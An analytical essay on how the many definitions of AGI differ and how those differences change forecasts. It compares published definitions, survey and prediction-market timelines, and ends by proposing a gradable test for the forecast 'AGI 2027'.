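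On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. That was probably too pessimistic even then, at least for some of the easier tasks, and it is more doubtful now. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video game task, though commercial games are much richer than ARC Prize's. The proof task requires an AI to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check, without a single failure. This looks within reach, since AI systems have written many computer-checked proofs in 2026. A judge could reasonably count the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP as a Nobel-caliber discovery if people contributed little to them. The bet leaves such questions to a panel.

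### Verdicts by definition

In the table, "not met" means that current systems lack something the definition requires. "Undetermined" means that the definition is too vague to apply or that the necessary tests are missing.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Unit of AI | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended range, including untrained tasks | None | One model | Language models have done this since 2023 | Met |
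| Chen and colleagues | Wide range of mental tasks | One person, not expert in everything | One model | Broad ability, expert level in several fields | Met |
| Forrester, first stage | Learning, collaborating, building tools | None | Model with harness | Astra narrowly passes, by Forrester's own grading | Met |
| Ngo, 1-hour AGI | Most mental tasks an expert does in an hour | Most experts in each field | Not specified | Strong on exams and code, patchy elsewhere | Undetermined |
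| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult at each task | Not specified | No finished list of tasks | Undetermined |
| Burnell and colleagues, above the median throughout | Ten mental faculties | Sample of adults with secondary education | Whole product | No scores from the proposed human sample | Undetermined |
| OpenAI, "generally smarter than humans" | Not specified | Not specified | Systems | Nothing to test against | Undetermined |
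| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | From ordinary adults to the best | Not ten separate systems | Some tasks within reach, no ruling | Undetermined |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains, full marks in each | Well-educated adult | Model without workarounds | Lasting memory still depends on workarounds | Not met |
| Chollet | Any skill a human can learn | A person learning the same skill | One system | Near-perfect on small games, little lasting learning | Not met |
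| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Highly autonomous systems | Best models below an employee's standard | Not met |
| Ngo, 1-month AGI | Most mental tasks an expert does in a month | Most experts in each field | Not specified | Time horizon of about a week, in a few fields | Not met |

Two of these verdicts are easier to dispute than the rest. The verdict for Chen and colleagues should be "undetermined" if they tolerate gaps in expertise but not in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for memory storage to pass, and both Forrester and Huxiu report that what Astra learns in one task does not carry over to the next. These reports support the verdict for Hendrycks and colleagues, though it may look too confident because their website had not published a score for any 2026 model.

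The best evidence on whether AI meets the Charter's standard is Hong's finding that none of the top models met an employee's standard. A single test of everyday tasks would not settle the question, but the Charter's standard is stricter, so even a system that barely failed Hong's tests would be far from meeting it.

The models that followed Astra change none of these verdicts. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 all score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but so did Astra. Hong's tests already included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

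### Changing one choice at a time

Comparing whole definitions does not show which of their differences matters, because they usually differ in several ways at once. A better method is to start from one fixed definition and change a single choice. Suppose that an AI counts as AGI if

*one model, in a minimal harness, has a higher average score than a randomly chosen adult on mental tasks that take up to an hour.*

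Current models almost certainly meet this. A random adult would score close to zero on most hour-long tasks that need special training. Models also do well on tasks that favor untrained people. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, though on different games. (At low reasoning effort it scored well below 48%, so even this result depends on the settings.)

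| Single change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Met |
| Random adult → one expert, tested on every subject | Met |
| Random adult → a different expert for each subject | Undetermined |
| One expert → a team of specialists | Undetermined |
| Average score → minimum in every ability | Not met |
| One hour → one month | Undetermined |
| Mental work → all work | Not met if about half of the tasks are physical |
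| Minimal harness → full system | Still met |

If the AI is compared with an expert instead of a random adult, the result depends on what "an expert" means. A cardiologist who takes the whole test is a layperson in most of it, so the AI would still have the higher average. If a different expert answers the questions in each field, the AI is compared with a specialist every time. Current models probably do not match the specialists in every field, judging by Hong's results and the low initial scores on GDPx.

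**From an expert to a team.** A team of specialists who send each question to the right member is about as hard to beat as a different expert for each subject. Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests that discussion may not add much within an hour. By 2025, AI had beaten typical or even top teams in mathematics and programming. Nobody has compared AI with teams across the full range of mental work, so whether AI would beat them overall remains an open question.

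Judging an AI by its weakest ability instead of its average across abilities reverses the verdict. If it has to match the median adult in every ability, one serious weakness is enough to fail. A model with no memory between sessions, for example, can't name someone it met yesterday, which most people can do in a second or two.

**From an hour to a month.** Longer tasks are harder for AI, but they are also hard for a random adult. Suppose that a model has a time horizon of 40 hours, and that its success falls with task length as it did for the best models in May 2026. It then has about a 28% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 160 hours:

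1 / [1 + (160/40)^(2/3)] ≈ 0.28

Most adults can't program, and few could learn enough in a month to do the same task. But most adults could probably manage a small shop for a month without forgetting to pay the rent. The average depends on how many tasks of each kind the test includes. If the comparison is with an expert in each field, the answer is much clearer, and current models fail.

If the comparison covers physical as well as mental work, the answer depends on the share of tasks that are physical, because a model without a body scores zero on them. Suppose the AI scores 90 on mental tasks and the adult scores 50 on both kinds. If a share q of the tasks is physical, the AI averages 90 × (1 − q), which is below the adult's 50 when q is more than 4/9, or about 44%. The AI would stay ahead on a list of tasks from office jobs, but might not on one that included a realistic amount of cooking,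 cleaning, driving and building.

**From a minimal harness to the full system.** Astra already beat the average tester with the standard harness, so raising its score to 99.9% does not change the verdict. The full system could change the verdict on a stricter test that requires a minimum in every ability. Memory features might let a system meet that requirement, for example by looking up the name of the person it met yesterday. The verdict would then change from "not met" to "undetermined", unless the definition rules out such aids, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does.

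The result is very different under a strict definition, such as one that requires a full system to match a specialist in every field, in every ability, on all kinds of work lasting up to a month. Current AI fails this test, and relaxing any one requirement would not change that. The system would still have to manage month-long projects if the test left out physical work, and it would still have to cook and lay bricks if tasks were limited to an hour. Comparing it with a random adult would not help either, because a random adult can clean a kitchen. Even an average score would still include long projects and physical work. Brockman and Todd disagree about more than one of these choices, so a concession on just one would not change either man's conclusion.

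## How does the choice of definition change forecasts?

Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2027 to 2050. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Much of the rest arises because forecasters often use "AGI" to mean different things.

### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 responses, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and at lower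 cost than human workers.

Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also told both groups to consider whether automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Both definitions include physical work, and both would accept a different machine for every job. Yet the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance were decades apart:

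| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. Full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do all the tasks in every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. But in the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent asked about tasks gave a 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave only a 2% chance that machines could do every occupation by then.

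Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but suggest it may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. They also point to two differences in how they presented the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case first probably pushed their dates later.

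Respondents may also have pictured a "task" as something short, like writing a report, and an "occupation" as everything an employee deals with over a year. Or they may have confused what is feasible with what employers would do. Even a specialist review from the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), makes this mistake. It states that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey question excluded it.

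The form of the question also affects forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away.

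Adamczewski found that people report the task date far more often than the occupation date. To prevent this selective reporting, he pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But the pooled forecast isn't an answer to either question. Publishing both dates is safer, since nobody knows why they differ.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 described the results as "coming soon", so the dates above are three years old. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a smaller survey from 2024, in which 63% of AI researchers thought AGI would arrive within 20 years.

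The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AGI forecasts, gives the median date as 2050.

LEAP's definition is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence in most respects. It leaves out physical work and a tenth of all other work, and it lets the AI cost more than a person. It is stricter only in using top experts as the comparison. Yet the panel's date is three years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023, when AI was much less capable. The difference in definitions cannot explain the later date, so the panel must differ from the researchers in its views or in how it answered. Sarma and colleagues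 similarly conclude from their review that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people in the same organization looking at the same data still give very different dates.

An earlier LEAP result shows how a forecast's meaning can change when it is reported. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute later corrected the report, according to an update in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

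### Metaculus's weaker and stronger questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and each has four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
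| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the math SAT, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Play or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |
| Median date | September 2027 | November 2030 |
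| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The dates are from Metaculus in the second half of 2026, when both questions were still open. Both questions require a single unified system that can, for instance, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in a game, so four specialist programs in one package would not qualify. Both compare the system with an individual person, and neither tests teamwork or a full day of professional work.

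The weaker question was still open largely because of one condition, which involves a 1984 Atari game. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that models had met every other condition, according to Blockchain News. Others could dispute that those conditions had been met. Language models learn from much of the public internet, so they have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check. Nobody has held the Loebner contest for years, so someone would have to decide what counts as an equivalent. It is also unclear whether a model that writes a separate program to play the Atari game is still one unified system.

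These details affect the dates because forecasters on the weaker question have to predict whether anyone will run an odd set of tests and whether Metaculus will accept the result, as well as how capable AI will be. The median was February 2027 in a snapshot from mid-2025 and June 2028 in one from mid-2026, even though AI improved greatly in that year. It then moved earlier again, to September 2027.

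The stronger question has the opposite problem, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold a job. The Manifold prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%. This is weak evidence, because the market was tiny and its creator will settle it by judging whether the winning system feels like AGI.

Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear. The median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, and far fewer people answered the one about superintelligence. But the order makes little sense if the three terms describe rising levels of ability, so forecasters may expect AI to be brilliant at research before a robot can build a model car.

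### One person or all of humanity

In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores the 2025 prediction as a miss. That verdict is reasonable if "smarter" means better at every kind of thinking. But Musk gave no test, and someone who averaged scores across hundreds of academic subjects could argue that AI had passed every individual by 2025.

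Ray Kurzweil left a much longer gap. In 1999 he predicted that computers would match the processing performance of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2050, according to *Four Phases of AGI*. This is a forecast about hardware, and matching a brain's performance doesn't supply the software to think with. But it allows a simple calculation. If an AI's capacity doubles every d months, and the capacities of n people simply add up, the time between matching one person and matching all n is

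gap = d × log₂(n)

For 8 billion people, log₂(n) is about 33, so Kurzweil's 27 years imply a doubling about every 10 months, and Musk's four years imply one about every six weeks.

People's abilities do not add up this neatly, so the real gap could be shorter. If a well-organized thousand people could match all of humanity at some problem, ten doublings would be enough. The gap would be longer if copies of the AI were scarce or badly coordinated. *Four Phases of AGI* notes that the biggest employers, both companies and governments, have workforces of between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions, so AI might beat any individual long before it beats a large institution. A forecast worded only as "smarter than humans" could refer to either end of that period.

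### Narrower milestones

Some forecasters have mostly replaced AGI with milestones that describe a particular change. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares AI with a whole department. The AI can be worse than a good engineer at some things, as long as losing it would hurt the company more than losing all the engineers.

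A later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", uses a stricter comparison. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. AI Futures Project calls the last stage superintelligence, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This seems to compare AI with individuals again, but on a much broader range of tasks.

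These definitions are clearer than "AGI", but forecasters still have to guess what AI needs in order to meet them. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he lowered the time horizon he thought it would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. On a steady trend of that kind, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by

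4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 months

or about a third of the total change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. This is closer to what the definition is about, though companies would have to measure it honestly.

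Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, has used milestones that don't compare AI with humans. In 2020 she forecast "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests two more vivid milestones inspired by Cotra: civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year, and probes leaving for other stars at nearly the speed of light. Nobody would argue about whether these had happened, but they would come too late to serve as a warning, and they depend on power plants and politics as well as on AI.

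| Forecast | Comparator | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, "AGI" (October 2026) | None given | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, Superhuman AI Researcher (November 2026) | A team of the world's best researchers, without AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (2026) | Individuals taking four tests | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder (April 2026) | All of a company's software engineers | 2028 |
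| Metaculus, general AI (2026) | Individuals taking four harder tests | 2030 |
| Cotra, transformative AI (2022) | None | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | Human workers at each task | 2047 |
| LEAP, AGI (2026) | Top-10% experts at each kind of work | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (2023) | Human workers in each occupation | 2116 |

The two forecasts that compare AI with a team have some of the earliest dates, even though a team is harder to beat than one of its members. They cover only software engineering and AI research, where models are already strong, and their forecasters expect faster progress than most. A forecast's date can therefore depend more on which tasks it covers and who made it than on whether it compares AI with one person or a team.

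The timing of a forecast also matters. The Superhuman AI Researcher should come after the Automated Coder, yet it has the earlier date in the table. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. By then, Lifland and colleagues all expected the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

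Narrow forecasts can also be checked against results, which isn't possible for a forecast of "AGI" unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Forecasters did worse over a longer period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated progress, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

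### Should people stop using the word?

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the term was useful when every AI system was far from meeting any of the definitions, because it pointed toward something much more capable and general. But AI has since improved unevenly, so it has met some definitions while remaining far from others. Had it improved evenly, it might have met them all at about the same time. Now one person who says "AGI" may mean a 2025 chatbot with tools, and another may mean AI that could run civilization without people.

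She recommends saying which change matters and why. Someone worried about mass unemployment could talk about AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, and someone worried about runaway progress about fully automated AI research. She would still use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of that word are already spreading, and people do already use it both for AI that beats the best individual and for AI that beats everyone together.

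In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden, large effects on the economy, because businesses need years or decades to adopt a new technology. If they are right, the date AGI arrives would be a poor guide to when jobs will disappear, even if AGI were perfectly defined. Their argument is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds a model can start using it the same day.

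*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that definitions of AGI present choices about values as if they were technical. OpenAI's Charter counts only paid work, which leaves out raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, though such tasks are no harder to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think a neutral definition is available, and they want more people to have a say in which kinds of AI are worth building. Their argument is a good reason for forecasters to state and defend the choices in their definitions, but a weaker reason to abandon the term AGI, because any replacement would involve similar choices.

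Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has defended the term "AGI" on the grounds that a vague destination can still give a clear direction until one is close. A driver going from London to the Highlands knows to head north without knowing exactly where the Highlands begin, but will need an address on arrival. Toner agrees that the term was useful in this way in the past, so she and Irving disagree mainly about how close AGI is now. She has the better case, because people now argue about whether particular products are AGI. The term still works as the name of a subject or a long-term aim, but a forecast that uses it needs to define it.

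### Turning "AGI 2027" into a question

The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, although Benaich grades his predictions every year. He rated the previous ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition, this one seems hard to grade. The deadline is also unclear, since the predictions cover the 12 months from October 2026, but "2027" could mean any time up to the end of December 2027.

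A version that someone could grade has to settle the five choices that any test of AGI involves. This is one way to do so:

| Choice | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 new tasks, 20 from each of 50 occupations, that need only a computer and take a professional one to five days |
| Comparator | One professional per task, chosen at random from people with at least five years' experience, working alone without generative AI |
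| One AI | One product on public sale, which may use several models but gets no human help and no changes once the organizers have chosen the tasks |
| Time and resources | One attempt each, with the AI limited to the professional's working time and fee |
| Pass mark | Expert judges, who do not know which is which, prefer the AI's work on at least 10 of the 20 tasks in at least 45 of the 50 occupations |

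The question is then whether an AI product will pass this test by December 31, 2027. An independent organization should choose the tasks and publish the rules in advance, with money set aside to run the test. If nobody runs it, the question should be void, so that forecasters don't have to guess whether anyone will, as they do with *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the average task takes three eight-hour days and professionals charge $60 an hour, the human work would cost about $1.4 million.

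The pass mark is stricter than it looks, because an AI exactly as good as a typical professional would fail. It would win each comparison half the time, so by chance it would win at least 10 of 20 tasks in about 59% of occupations, or 29 of the 50. An AI would have to win about 61% of comparisons in every occupation to have a roughly even chance of passing. A forecaster who wants "AGI" to mean equality with a typical professional would need to lower the required number of occupations to about 29.

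Benaich might reply that this is not what he meant. He could change any row of the table, as long as he did so before knowing the result. Someone who wants to forecast when AI will replace departments should compare it with a team of professionals who choose how to divide the work, on projects that need several kinds of expertise. The team should get one submission, and the AI's budget should cover the whole team's fees. Asking the same forecasters both questions would show how many years they expect between AI matching one professional and AI matching a team.
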